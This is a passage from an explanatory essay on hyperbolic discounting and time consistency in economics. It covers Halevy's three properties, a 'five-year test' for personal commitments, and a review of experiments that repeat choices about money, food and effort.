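This is exactly the hyperbolic function, although every hazard rate in the average is constant.

Now let T years pass without the loss. Survival is evidence that the hazard is low, so the person should update their beliefs. The new density is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + T)), which is again an exponential distribution, but with the smaller mean k/(1 + kT). The weight on an outcome a further t years away becomes

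(1 + kT)/(1 + kT + kt)

This is the original weight on that calendar date, D(T + t), divided by D(T). The weights on all remaining dates have grown by the same factor, so the person still ranks outcomes on those dates as they did at the beginning.

Suppose someone has an illness of unknown severity, and their prior for the yearly hazard of dying has a mean of 0.25. Today the retraining course is worth −0.40 to them if it starts now and +0.36 if it starts in five years, the same as for the hyperbolic person. If they are alive in five years, the mean hazard will have fallen to about 0.11 and the course will be worth −10 + 12 × 0.9 = +0.80, so they will start it as planned, whereas the hyperbolic person will refuse.

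Economists use "hyperbolic discounting" in two senses, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005). Some mean that, at a single date, a person is more patient about distant choices than about near ones. Others mean that a person becomes less patient about the same choice as it approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the second sense with an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes they tend to put it off. Sozou's model cannot explain this. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that it even predicts a person "more resolved" to do the work on 1 April as the date approaches. The difference in value between the two dates does grow, but only because both weights grow in proportion, so the ranking does not change.

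The result holds well beyond Sozou's prior. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved that, whatever pattern the hazard follows, a person who updates correctly on having survived keeps to their plans exactly when their pure time preference has a constant rate. If the hazard falls with time, the person will look hyperbolic in a survey taken on a single day. Halevy suggests that many promises carry such a hazard. A promise for next week may well be broken, but someone who has kept a promise for a year is unlikely to break it in the following week. Known mortality does not fit this pattern, because the risk of death rises throughout adult life. Halevy therefore assumes that people do not know how frail they are and learn about it from surviving. If they learn enough, this can outweigh the effect of ageing.

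Learning can also make someone reverse a preference without being inconsistent. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, while crows may strip either one. As an invented example, suppose the raspberries are worth 1 and are due to ripen in 5 days, and the blackberries are worth 1.4 and are due in 10. The crows' hazard rate is 0.1 a day, and each bush has a 5 per cent chance of ripening early on any given day. At first, the raspberries have an expected value of 0.65 and the blackberries 0.70. If neither has ripened after four days, the raspberries are worth 0.91 and the blackberries 0.88, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. This happens because the chance of early ripening added more to the value of the blackberries, and four days of that chance have passed. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution could have turned such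 sensible switching into an urge, which would mislead an animal or a person when the dates are fixed.

### Weights tied to a date or an age

Rasmusen argues that the shape of the discount curve matters less than whether a person ties its rates to calendar years or to delays. Suppose that two people in 2030 both discount at 20 per cent between 2030 and 2031 and at 10 per cent between 2035 and 2036, so that an observer could not tell them apart by their weights in that year. The first ties the rates to calendar years. In 2035 this person still discounts 2036 by 10 per cent, values the course at +0.80, and starts it. The second ties the rates to delays, and so in 2035 discounts 2036 by 20 per cent and refuses the course.

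Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, found a general test for time consistency. They let a person have a separate list of weights at every evaluation date, with one weight for each remaining outcome date. The person is time consistent in every possible situation if and only if each later list can be made by removing the past dates from the first list and multiplying the remaining weights by a single number. For the survivor of the illness, that number is 2.25 after five years.

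The first half of the proof is that multiplying every weight by the same positive number cannot change which plan is best. For the other half, suppose that the relative weight of two dates does change. Then the person will rank some pair of outcomes differently at different times. The hyperbolic person gives 2036 0.9 times the weight of 2035 when they decide in 2030, but only 0.8 times when they decide in 2035. The course has a cost of 10 in 2035 and a benefit of 12 in 2036, so it is worth taking only if the ratio of the two weights is at least 0.83. They therefore accept it in 2030 and refuse it in 2035.

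Two people can start with the same discount weights and still differ in how consistent they are over time. In 2030, both might give full weight to everything before 2040 and none to anything later. One has a fixed horizon, perhaps because they expect to die in 2040, and always keeps to their plans. The other always looks ten years ahead, so each year they begin to care about a year they had previously ignored. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent with a moving horizon counts only the current period and the next. It can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 in the next period, 3/4 in the one after that, and so on. The next reward is always larger, so the agent always waits and never receives anything.

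They also proved that an almost consistent agent loses little, judged by its first list of weights, if the changes from each list to the next are small in total, since even small changes can add up over many periods. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly found that even a slight present bias can leave a naive person much worse off when they keep putting off something unpleasant.

Drouhin's age-based weights are one case of a wider result. The discount rate can vary with the age at which an outcome happens without causing reversals, as long as it does not also depend on the age at which the person decides. For example, a 30-year-old can apply a lower discount rate to the years after 35 than to the years before and still keep to their plans.

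## Asking whether a choice acceptable in five years is acceptable now

In 2030, the hyperbolic person and the person with an illness of unknown severity give the same answers about retraining, but only the second, if they survive, starts in 2035 as planned. Anyone checking their own plans faces the same difficulty, because they can consult only their present self. In the five-year test, a person who would accept something in five years asks whether they would also accept it now. If the answers differ, what the difference means depends on whether they still accept it when the five years are up, which they can't know until then.

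### A common piece of advice

Some writers offer this question as advice to people who take on too much. The economist Tim Harford (2015), in *The power of saying no*, suggests asking, "If I had to do this today, would I agree to it?", because every distant commitment eventually becomes imminent. The writer Austin Kleon passes on a shorter version from the journalist David Plotz, "Would I do it tomorrow?" Plotz advises people to ignore the date on an invitation and think about what they would have to cancel if the event were tomorrow, such as a daughter's football match or a visit from an old friend.

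Experimenters had been making the same comparison for decades. In *"Economics and Psychology"?*, Rubinstein (2003) recounts an example that the economist Richard Thaler published in 1981. Some people prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. In a study by Ainslie and Haslam, most people said they would rather have a $100 cheque now than a $200 cheque they could cash in two years, but the same people did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. In both cases the researchers delayed the two options equally and checked whether the ranking changed. The five-year test is an informal version of this method, in which one option is usually to do nothing.

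Harford's question can change the timing of some consequences of a choice but not others. In his example of an invitation to become a school governor, saying yes brings an immediate glow of gratitude whenever the work begins, so imagining the work today changes only when the work happens. Suppose the pleasure is worth 1 unit now and the work is worth −2 units in five years. Someone who discounts at a constant 15 per cent a year gives the work a weight of 0.44, so agreeing is worth about +0.11 to them. If the work were today, agreeing would be worth −1, so their answer would change despite their constant discount rate. A test of discounting must therefore keep the same interval between the burden and the benefit, as the retraining example does.

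### Three answers and three properties

Suppose that the person first considers the course in 2030. Three answers matter:

- A is their view in 2030 of starting in 2030.
- B is their view in 2030 of starting in 2035.
- C is their view in 2035 of starting in 2035.

Comparing A and B tests stationarity, because they have the same evaluation date. Comparing B and C tests time consistency, because they concern the same course on the same calendar dates. Comparing A and C, which both concern an immediate start, tests time invariance, or whether the person ranks outcomes at given delays the same way whenever they are asked.

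Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines the three properties exactly. Let (x, s) stand for outcome x on date s, and let ∼ₜ mean "is exactly as good as, in the person's judgement on date t". Suppose that

(x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b)

so that on date t the person is indifferent between x after a delay of a and y after a delay of b. Let u be any other date. Each property requires a second indifference to hold whenever the first one does, and the first to hold whenever the second does:

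- Stationarity: (x, u + a) ∼ₜ (y, u + b). The outcomes move, but the evaluation date stays where it was.
- Time consistency: (x, t + a) ∼ᵤ (y, t + b). The evaluation date moves, but the outcomes stay where they were.
- Time invariance: (x, u + a) ∼ᵤ (y, u + b). The outcomes and the evaluation date move together.

Halevy compares time invariance to measuring time with a stopwatch, which starts from zero at every evaluation date. He states the definitions for single payments but notes that they extend easily to sequences, such as a cost followed by a benefit.

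### Why any two properties imply the third

Halevy's three-line proof assumes that a person is time invariant and time consistent, and starts again from (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b).

1. By time invariance, this holds exactly when (x, u + a) ∼ᵤ (y, u + b).
2. By time consistency, that holds exactly when (x, u + a) ∼ₜ (y, u + b).

The starting point and step 2 together are the definition of stationarity. The other two cases work similarly. If the person is time invariant and stationary, time invariance again gives (x, u + a) ∼ᵤ (y, u + b). Stationarity then lets us move both outcomes back to get (x, t + a) ∼ᵤ (y, t + b), as time consistency requires. If the person is time consistent and stationary, time consistency gives (x, t + a) ∼ᵤ (y, t + b). Stationarity then lets us move both outcomes forward to get (x, u + a) ∼ᵤ (y, u + b), as time invariance requires.

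In the retraining course example, this simply means that if A agrees with C and C agrees with B, then A agrees with B. Drouhin infers that if one property holds and another fails, the third must fail too.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) uses Halevy's result to give a reason for stationarity, which Fishburn and Rubinstein had been unable to defend on psychological grounds. If someone's preferences do not depend on the calendar date, and they later choose as they planned, their preferences must be stationary. But the argument depends on the first condition, and it is not obviously a fault if people's preferences change as their lives do.

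The five-year test uses only A and B. To predict from a mismatch that the person will back out, we have to assume that C will be the same as A. Most research on present bias had made this assumption without stating it, and Halevy's experiment suggests that it is often false.

### What each pattern of answers shows

The table gives the value of the course to four people from earlier sections. A positive value means the person accepts.

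| Person | A: start now | B: start in five years | C: start when the five years are up | Properties that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts at a constant 3 per cent | +1.64 | +1.41 | +1.64 | None |
| Discounts at 3 per cent in 2030 and at 20 per cent in 2035 | +1.64 | +1.41 | −0.40 | Time consistency and time invariance |
| Has an illness of unknown severity | −0.40 | +0.36 | +0.80 | Stationarity and time invariance |
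| Discounts hyperbolically | −0.40 | +0.36 | −0.40 | Stationarity and time consistency |

Their answers in 2030 would not distinguish the first two people from each other, or the last two. So whether A and B match does not show whether the person will keep to the plan.

An event that someone could not have foreseen can change their discount rate. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) compares Italians interviewed before and after a 2009 earthquake. People in the affected area reported much lower discount factors within weeks of the earthquake, and still did in 2011 and 2013. A resident who tested a plan in 2008 and found that A and B matched might still have wanted to abandon it in 2013.

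A match is also weaker evidence than a mismatch, even about stationarity. Stationarity must hold for every pair of outcomes, so a single mismatch refutes it, but a person who violates it can still give matching answers about some pairs. The hyperbolic person requires a benefit of at least 12.5 units for a cost of 10 if they start now, and about 11.1 if they start in five years. Their answers about the course differ because its benefit, 12, falls between those amounts. With the same discount function, they would accept a course with a benefit of 15 at either date and refuse one with a benefit of 11 at either date.

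Asking how large the benefit would have to be is therefore more informative. With amounts, all three answers can differ, in which case all three properties fail. That cannot happen when the only possible answers are yes and no. Researchers usually ask for amounts of some kind. In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017), people in rural Nigeria each divided a gift of vouchers between an earlier and a later date three times, in decisions that correspond to A, B and C.

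Even B and C together may not settle whether someone is time consistent, because that person may have learned something in between. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, imagine people who choose a snack a week in advance. On the day, each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1 unit. On average the healthy snack is better by 0.2 units, so everyone chooses it in advance, but on the day four out of five want to switch. All of them are time consistent, because they would have made the same choices a week earlier if they had known how they would feel.

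Strack and Taubinsky prove that, with two options, an observer who sees only a person's rankings can rule out time consistency only if the later choice is certain to reverse the earlier one. If there is any chance that the person will stick to the plan, they may have chosen it because so much was at stake in that case. The observer can do better with another good whose value to the person does not change with new information, such as money in the distant future, because it provides a fixed measure of how much each option matters at both dates.

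### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

A mismatch doesn't show that someone's preferences are inconsistent if a person who discounts at a constant rate could give the same two answers. The most common reason for such a mismatch is that the person expects their circumstances to change. For the parent with a small child in the earlier example, the course costs 15 units now and 10 in five years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it is worth −3.36 if it starts now and +1.41 if it starts in five years. If the child is at school in 2035, as the parent expected, C will be +1.64 and the parent will go. Changes in a person's finances can have a similar effect. Halevy suggests that some of the students in his experiment took every immediate payment because they had no cash that week, and Janssens and colleagues warn that changes in a household's finances can look like hyperbolic discounting.

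This reason is only as good as the forecast behind it. If money is short every year, the person should not expect to be better able to afford the course in 2035. People often misjudge how busy they will be and what they will want, so "things will be different by then" can be a sound reason but is also an easy excuse.

Tastes may also change with age. A 30-year-old who expects evenings in a classroom to bother them less at 35 may refuse the course now but plan to take it then. This violates stationarity, but they will keep to the plan if the forecast is right.

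Growing older also leaves fewer years in which to benefit. Suppose that someone of 50 will retire at 65, and that the course costs 10 units in its first year and then brings 1 unit in every remaining year of work. If they start now, they benefit for 14 years, and at a discount rate of 3 per cent the course is worth +1.22. If they start at 55, they benefit for only nine years, and the course is worth −1.93, valued at age 50. They would therefore start now but not in five years, and at 55 they will still refuse, because the course will be worth −2.25 to them then.

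Someone may also accept a choice in five years but not now because they need time to prepare, without having inconsistent preferences. They might need a year, for example, to save enough to live on while they train. But a person who needs a year to prepare has no reason to ask for five, and they should be saving by 2034 at the latest. If they aren't, they can expect to be as unready in 2035 as they were in 2030. Strotz rejected this explanation for the army's recruits on similar grounds.

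Waiting can also bring information. Suppose the benefit of the course is equally likely to be 18 or 2 units, and the person will find out which before 2035. The average benefit is 10, so at a discount rate of 3 per cent the course is worth −0.30 if it starts now, and the person refuses it. A place in 2035 is worth +3.20 if they can withdraw, because they will go only if the benefit is 18. If they cannot withdraw, the place is worth −0.26 and they refuse that too. Someone who agrees to take the course in five years may therefore only want to keep the option open.

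Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji (2002), in *Can We Really Observe Hyperbolic Discounting?*, argue that uncertainty produces mismatches even when nobody is waiting for news. People know how hungry, tired or bored they are today, but for a day three months away they can consider only how they feel on average. In one of the paper's calculations, everyone discounts at a constant rate of about 4 per cent a year, and how much they enjoy a good varies randomly from day to day. All prefer 11 units of the good in 101 days to 10 units in 100 days, but 52 per cent choose 10 units today over 11 tomorrow because they happen to want the good especially strongly today.

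Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji also propose a way to tell this uncertainty apart from hyperbolic discounting. They offered students 180 minutes of video games over three future days, either fixed at an hour a day or divided as the students liked. People who discount at a constant rate never lose by having the choice, and they gain if their moods vary. Hyperbolic discounters who know they will play too much on the first day may prefer the fixed hours. Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji found hyperbolic behaviour much less common than earlier experiments had suggested. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, applied the same idea to people who say they value their privacy but give their data away for little. These people tended to choose flexibility over binding themselves in advance, which Cofone takes as evidence that they are uncertain about the risks rather than tempted.

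Someone who agrees to start the retraining course in five years could likewise ask whether they would pay a little to be able to withdraw, or to make withdrawal impossible. Wanting to be bound is good evidence that they expect to be tempted, but a wish to stay free is weaker evidence that they won't be, because a naive person doesn't foresee the temptation and so sees no need to bind themselves.

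### Wine today and wine in ten days

A choice also depends on what happens before and after it. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but does not want it every day. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but they know they will drink some in nine days. So they want wine today but not in ten days, which violates stationarity. When the tenth day comes, they still do not want wine, so their preference about that day has not changed. Of the three answers, A is yes, and B and C are no.

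Halevy's result implies that time invariance must also fail, and it does, because the person wants wine immediately on the first day but not on the tenth. Schwarz finds this odd, because the person's taste for wine has not changed. On both days they find wine welcome after a day without it and unwelcome after a day with it. He concludes that time invariance is stronger than it looks, because it requires a person's basic preferences to stay the same and also rules out any effect of what happens around each date.

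Schwarz argues that Halevy assumes separability across time, which means that a person's ranking of outcomes at some dates does not depend on what happens at others. Halevy says in a footnote that he imposes no such restriction. Schwarz replies that anyone who speaks of preferring x on one date to y on another, without mentioning the rest of the person's life, assumes that the rest makes no difference. Fishburn and Rubinstein had suggested reading such a preference as a comparison between two whole histories in which nothing else happens. Schwarz objects that hardly any real choices are between such histories.

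The charge does not affect the proof, which holds for any rankings that fit the definitions. The wine drinker is not a counterexample, because Halevy's result applies only to people who satisfy two of the three properties, and the wine drinker satisfies one. Halevy could treat yesterday's wine like a lack of cash, as a change in background that makes preferences vary with time. But then a failure of time invariance would no longer show that anyone's tastes have changed, and Schwarz is right that this makes the condition much less innocent. If we compare whole histories, including the past, the wine drinker's preferences are the same on both days. But Schwarz points out that, under that definition, time invariance and time consistency no longer imply that moving only the glass of wine to another time leaves the ranking unchanged.

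How someone feels about the retraining course also depends on what they do before it. Someone who has just finished four years of exams may dread another year of study now but welcome one in five years. If they later plan to start in 2040, straight after a different course, they may dread that year too. Moving only the retraining course to another date can therefore change the answer, even if the person's tastes and discount rate stay constant.

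### A controlled version of the question

To find out whether delay alone makes the difference, the person should keep everything else the same. It is hard to imagine a distant year in which nothing has changed, so it may be easier to bring the expected circumstances forward. The question then becomes:

*Suppose that everything you expect to be true in five years were true today: your age, health, family, money and years of work left, the preparation you will have done, what you will know, and what will come just before and after the course. You could not withdraw once you had agreed. Would you start this morning?*

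The person should compare their answer about the imagined present with their answer about a binding place in five years. The parent says yes to both, because in the imagined present their child is already at school. The person with the illness also says yes to both, because they imagine having survived five years and so having learned that the illness is probably mild. The person who discounts hyperbolically accepts the place in five years but still refuses to start this morning, because the burden is just as immediate in the imagined circumstances.

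With this version, people only have to consider an immediate start now, which even a naive person can do. They don't have to predict how they will feel about one in 2035. Their answer still relies on their forecast of their circumstances. To see how much, they can ask whether they would still accept the place if their life in five years were exactly as it is now. If not, their agreement depends entirely on the changes they expect, and they should ask how likely those are. Plotz's advice to picture tomorrow's cancelled plans has a similar purpose. It assumes that a week in the distant future will be as full as this one, which is often true of work and social events but would mislead the parent.

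Even a mismatch that survives these controls may not come from discounting. Rubinstein argues that people often simplify a choice by ignoring whatever is similar in the two options. Five years and six years seem alike, so a person may compare only the cost of 10 with the benefit of 12 and accept. Now and next year seem different, so the person may take the delay into account and refuse. To support this, he asked one group of students to choose between $467 on a date about two years away and $607.07 a year after that, and 55 per cent chose to wait. Another group chose between $467 and $467.39 a day later, with both dates at the end of that same one-year wait, and 54 per cent refused to wait the extra day.

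Falling discount rates cannot explain why the same person would give both of those answers. Someone who will not wait the last day of the year for 39 cents should want at least as much for each earlier day. Over 365 days that comes to at least $142.35, more than the $140.07 on offer for the whole year. If similarity explains the mismatch over retraining, the person may still back out in 2035, as the hyperbolic person might, but because now and next year will look different again.

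It is also useful to ask the reverse question, whether the person would accept in five years what they accept now. This works better for pleasures whose drawbacks come later. For example, a loan might bring 10 units immediately and cost 12 a year later, which is the retraining course with its signs reversed. Today, the hyperbolic person values the loan at +0.40 if they receive it now and −0.36 if they receive it in five years. They would therefore sign for it now, but would not agree today to sign for the same loan in five years. Someone who discounts at a constant 3 per cent refuses it at both dates.

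The direction of a mismatch can therefore rule out some explanations. When a single cost comes before a single benefit, present bias can make a person refuse to do now what they would agree to do later, but not the reverse. The 50-year-old who would start the course now but not at 55 must have some other reason, such as the approach of retirement.

### Which answer is mistaken

When A and B differ for no innocent reason, the person can make them agree by changing either one. Someone who refuses to retrain now but would do so in five years could cancel the later place or start the course today. Harford's rule favours cancelling, because he has in mind people who agree to distant requests and regret it when the work arrives. A post on the blog of Beeminder, which charges users when they fall behind on their goals, contrasts his rule with Adam Wolf's suggestion to commit now to something that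 will start in 30 days, because people agree to a goal more easily when they do not have to begin at once. Wolf trusts the distant answer and treats the reluctance to start now as the obstacle.

The post's author agrees with both pieces of advice, and they suit different cases. Someone who keeps agreeing to give talks may be underrating the work when it is far off, while someone who never starts exercising may be overrating the effort when it is near. The test gives the same result for both people, who would accept the choice later but not now. The hyperbolic person's −0.40 and +0.36 come from one discount function applied to the same cost and benefit, and the calculation gives no reason to treat either number as the better measure of what the course is worth.

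## Experiments that put the same choice to people twice

Most experiments on discounting, like the five-year test, compare answers that people give in one sitting. In 1995, for example, Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people a choice between a sum of money and a larger sum four weeks after it. 82 per cent preferred the smaller sum when it was available immediately, but only 37 per cent did when it was 26 weeks away. The share of people who are more patient about distant choices than about near ones varies a good deal between studies. Halevy lists one study that found 17 per cent and another that found 54 per cent.

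Such results show that many people violate stationarity, but they don't show that those people will abandon their plans. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) imagine a teenage boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He would rather have $100 now than $110 in four weeks, because he wants to buy her a present, but he would rather have $110 in 30 weeks than $100 in 26. After 26 weeks, the birthday will be long past, so he will still be happy to wait for the $110. Far fewer researchers have gone back to ask the same people again.

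### Going back to ask about money

Halevy's subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. His assistants ran the experiment in mandatory weekly tutorials, so nobody needed to make a special trip to collect a later payment. Each student chose between $100 immediately and various amounts a week later, from $99 to $110, which showed how much they required to wait. They then made the same choices between $100 in four weeks and the various amounts in five. Four weeks later, they chose again between $100 immediately and the various amounts a week later. The three amounts they required correspond to A, B and C in the retraining example. The students also answered similar questions about $10, and a random draw decided which of them received the larger sums.

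A coin toss decided whether a student's early or late decision about the last two weeks would count. This gave students a reason to take both decisions seriously, but some might have given the same answer twice to remove the uncertainty. So Halevy repeated the experiment with 59 students who did not know they would choose again, and counted only their later decisions. The results were similar.

The table classifies the 117 students in the main experiment by their answers about $100. In the strict count, two answers match only if the amounts are identical. The loose count allows a difference of $1, the smallest step on the lists.

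| Properties that the student's answers satisfied | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 56 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 24 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 14 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 11 |
| None | 24 | 12 |

Seventy students (60 per cent) were time consistent on the loose count, and 56 (48 per cent) on the strict count. About three-quarters of the 56 had also given matching answers in the first sitting. The other quarter had given answers that suggested they would break their plan, but they kept to it. About half of the 47 students who were inconsistent on the loose count had given matching answers in the first sitting, so a one-sitting study would have given no sign that those students would change.

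Students' answers at the first sitting partly predicted whether they would keep to their plans. On the strict count, 62 per cent of those with matching answers did so, compared with 29 per cent of those with a mismatch. In the repeat experiment, the figures were 65 and 12 per cent. Part of this difference may come from careless answers, since someone who picks amounts haphazardly will probably fail both tests.

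Few students behaved like the hyperbolic person in the retraining example, who is time invariant but violates the other two properties. Twelve students fit this pattern on the strict count, but only three of them were less patient about immediate payments than about distant ones, and the other nine had the opposite bias. Of all 61 students whose later choices differed from their plans, 37 had become less patient, which Halevy found was not significantly different from half.

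Lack of cash may explain many of those 37 cases. Eighteen of the 37 were among the 25 students who took every immediate payment on offer in at least one of the two sittings. On average, students wanted $103.68 to wait a week instead of taking $100 immediately at the start of the experiment, and $104.92 four weeks later. Other students seem to have allowed for risk. About half of the 15 who were time consistent but not stationary were less patient about immediate payments, as they would be if they did not yet trust the experimenters to pay later. The other half were less patient about distant payments, perhaps because they thought they were more likely to miss tutorials near the end of term.

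Janssens and colleagues asked 240 people in rural Nigeria to divide their vouchers again after two months. Of the participants, 43.4 per cent violated time consistency, but only 24.2 per cent violated both time consistency and stationarity, as a hyperbolic discounter would. In nearly half of the cases where people violated both, one violation was towards the present and the other towards the future. People who violated only time consistency had less access to informal credit than the other participants and had lost more wealth between the two decisions. The earliest vouchers arrived the next day, so the experiment may have understated the attraction of an immediate reward.

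Students and villagers may not be typical of a whole population. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, recruited from a random sample of the Danish civil register. In autumn 2009, 413 adults chose between a smaller sum, either 1,500 or 3,000 kroner, and a larger sum paid two weeks to a year later. Between April and October 2010, 182 of them made such choices again. Both times they also chose between lotteries, which let the researchers estimate how quickly the value of extra money falls as people have more of it and avoid mistaking this for discounting. The researchers also corrected for the possibility that people who agreed to take part, or to come back, had unusual preferences.

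In 2009 the estimated β was 1.002, practically no present bias, and the discount rate was 10.9 per cent a year. In 2010 β was 0.989 and the rate was 7.5 per cent. The participants were still inconsistent over time, because their discount rate had fallen. If we ignore the falling value of extra money, someone with the average preferences would have chosen 3,000 kroner in 2011 over 3,300 in 2012 when asked in 2009, but by 2010 would have preferred to wait for the larger sum. They would have changed their plan because they had become more patient, unlike someone who abandons a diet.

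Read and colleagues examined which way people change their minds. In their first experiment, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between sums such as £20 within a day and £21 in a week. In the first week, 47 per cent took the earlier sum if it was due within a day, but only 38 or 39 per cent did if it was due later, a mild violation of stationarity. But as the dates approached, people switched to the earlier sum 44 times and to the later sum 42 times.

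In the second experiment, the researchers made the early reward more immediate. They offered 201 Americans a $20 gift certificate in three weeks or a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, they unexpectedly let the participants choose again, and emailed every $20 certificate within the hour. Nineteen people switched to the earlier certificate and 20 to the later one. Some of those who became less patient said their circumstances had changed, including one woman who had realised her husband's birthday was coming up.

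Two older studies found strong tendencies to switch, but in opposite directions. In 1983 George Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme a sum on Friday or 25 per cent more on the following Monday. The patients switched to the earlier money 26 times and to the later money four times. In 2009 Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler reported a similar experiment with 38 business students, who switched to the earlier money 29 times and to the later money 66 times. Read and colleagues suspect that the participants influenced one another, since the members of each group met daily. Patients could have encouraged each other to take cash for the weekend, while business students could have pointed out which option paid more. Some of the patients may also have given their first choice less thought because they knew it was not binding.

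### What a choice about money measures

Cohen and colleagues searched the literature and found that more than 60 per cent of recent papers measuring discounting used choices between earlier and later money. Such choices show how people weigh earlier and later utility only if they consume the money when they receive it. People who can save or borrow have no reason to do so. Only someone who can do neither, or who gives no thought to the future, would spend every payment at once.

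Suppose someone with £500 in the bank badly wants a good dinner tonight, and an experimenter offers them £40 now or £44 in a month. They can choose the £44 and pay for dinner from their savings. Their choice shows they know 10 per cent a month is more than their bank pays, but they could be extremely present-biased about dinners and still choose the later payment every time.

For someone without savings or credit, money and consumption are more closely connected. But their choices then depend heavily on how short of cash they are that week, as seems to have happened with some of Halevy's students and in Nigeria. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about present bias from choices about money in either case. Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference nearly always explain less than 5 per cent of the differences between people in economic behaviour that involves waiting.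 They expect better methods to raise this figure only slightly, because many other things affect such behaviour.

### Hyperbolic answers without any delay

Questions about money and delay also require arithmetic that most people do not do exactly. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether this alone could produce hyperbolic answers. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months, and immediate payments that shrank by a fixed proportion several times. For example, $50 shrunk by 4 per cent twelve times is worth 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. Because the shrunken payments involved no delay, valuing them at any other amount was a mistake that could cost the participant money.

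People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. If we treat each reduction as a month's delay, their answers look like hyperbolic discounting. The annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 4.8 percentage points for every twelve extra reductions. With real delays it fell by 5.6 points for every extra year, so the pattern was 86 per cent as strong without delays. A standard analysis of the answers without delays produced a β of 0.85. People's answers to the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.34.

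In another experiment with 645 people, Enke and colleagues repeated some questions about delayed payments and asked participants how sure they were of their answers. When people were certain and gave the same answer twice, the implied discount rate fell only about a tenth as steeply as in the other cases. It fell more steeply when the researchers wrote the sums or dates in a needlessly complicated way, such as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12 for $40.

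Delays of up to seven years were practical only because the payments were hypothetical, so the results are relevant to how people say they value the distant future. Someone who discounts a payment in seven years only slightly more than a payment in three may not have worked out how much difference four more years should make by their own standards, rather than having special concern for their older self.

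Difficulty does not explain every mismatch. When Enke and colleagues estimated present bias by moving both payments later by the same amount, people's uncertainty and inconsistency did not distort the estimate. The five-year test makes the same kind of comparison. Enke and colleagues' result therefore casts more doubt on the shape of the hyperbolic curve than on the observation that people treat immediate choices differently.

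### Food and work

Researchers have increasingly used food and effort in these experiments instead of money, which people can save or borrow. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose between fruit and junk food, such as chocolate, to be delivered a week later. When the snacks arrived, they let people choose again. About 50 per cent had chosen fruit in advance, but only about 20 per cent took it on the day. In the figures Read and colleagues give for four groups of 50, a total of 70 people switched from fruit to junk food and five switched the other way.

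Differences in hunger between the two occasions cannot account for all of these switches. In one group, people were full both times, and 23 of them still switched to junk food while only one switched to fruit. Present bias could explain this, but Read and colleagues point out that the snack was also in front of people when they made the second choice, which could itself have made them want it. The smell of frying bacon can make someone want bacon even if it will take longer to cook than the alternative. In everyday life, food close at hand is nearly always also available soon.

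Calling the switch hyperbolic discounting also assumes that junk food brings its benefits early and fruit brings them late. This is plausible for snacks, but the same explanation would explain nothing about a person who always books a Thai restaurant and then goes to a Greek one. Read and colleagues also discuss a 1984 study, which researchers often cite as an example of hyperbolic discounting, of women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia and changed their minds when labour became painful. But almost all of the women who changed their minds were having their first child, and most of those who had been through labour before kept to their plans.

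When the choice is about work, researchers can control exactly what people have to do on each date. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) had people divide tasks between two dates in advance, then divide them again when the earlier date arrived. People showed considerably more present bias about work than about money, for which a companion experiment found very little. Augenblick and his colleagues also reported that people with more present bias about work were more likely to accept a commitment device.

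Halevy objects that people made the first decision about work in a laboratory and the second online. He also suspects that the method of payment caused some of the inconsistency, because the researchers carried out only one of each person's decisions, and the early and late ones had different chances of being chosen. A newer experiment suggests that such uncertainty may instead hide present bias. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, two days ahead and again when the work was about to begin. Their present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect.

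Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, measured present bias over both effort and money in the same people. Over three days, online participants decided how many jobs to do on each day at wages of 1 to 9 pence a job. The work was typing out sequences of characters, and each job took longer than the one before. Participants received all their earnings on the evening of the third day. The researchers could therefore compare decisions about same-day work with decisions about later work, and decisions made on the day of payment with decisions made earlier.

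Participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day. The estimated β for work was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the method. For money it was between 0.95 and 1.09, which the researchers could not distinguish from 1. Individuals varied widely around this average, with 41 leaning towards the present and 39 towards the future. Participants partly foresaw their reluctance to work, predicting a difference of 10 per cent.

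The main analysis used a small sample, 80 of the 108 people who completed all three days. The researchers excluded, among others, those who most often chose less work for later days than for earlier ones. They did this to remove confused answers, but it probably also removed some people who really prefer to get work over with, which may have made present bias look stronger.

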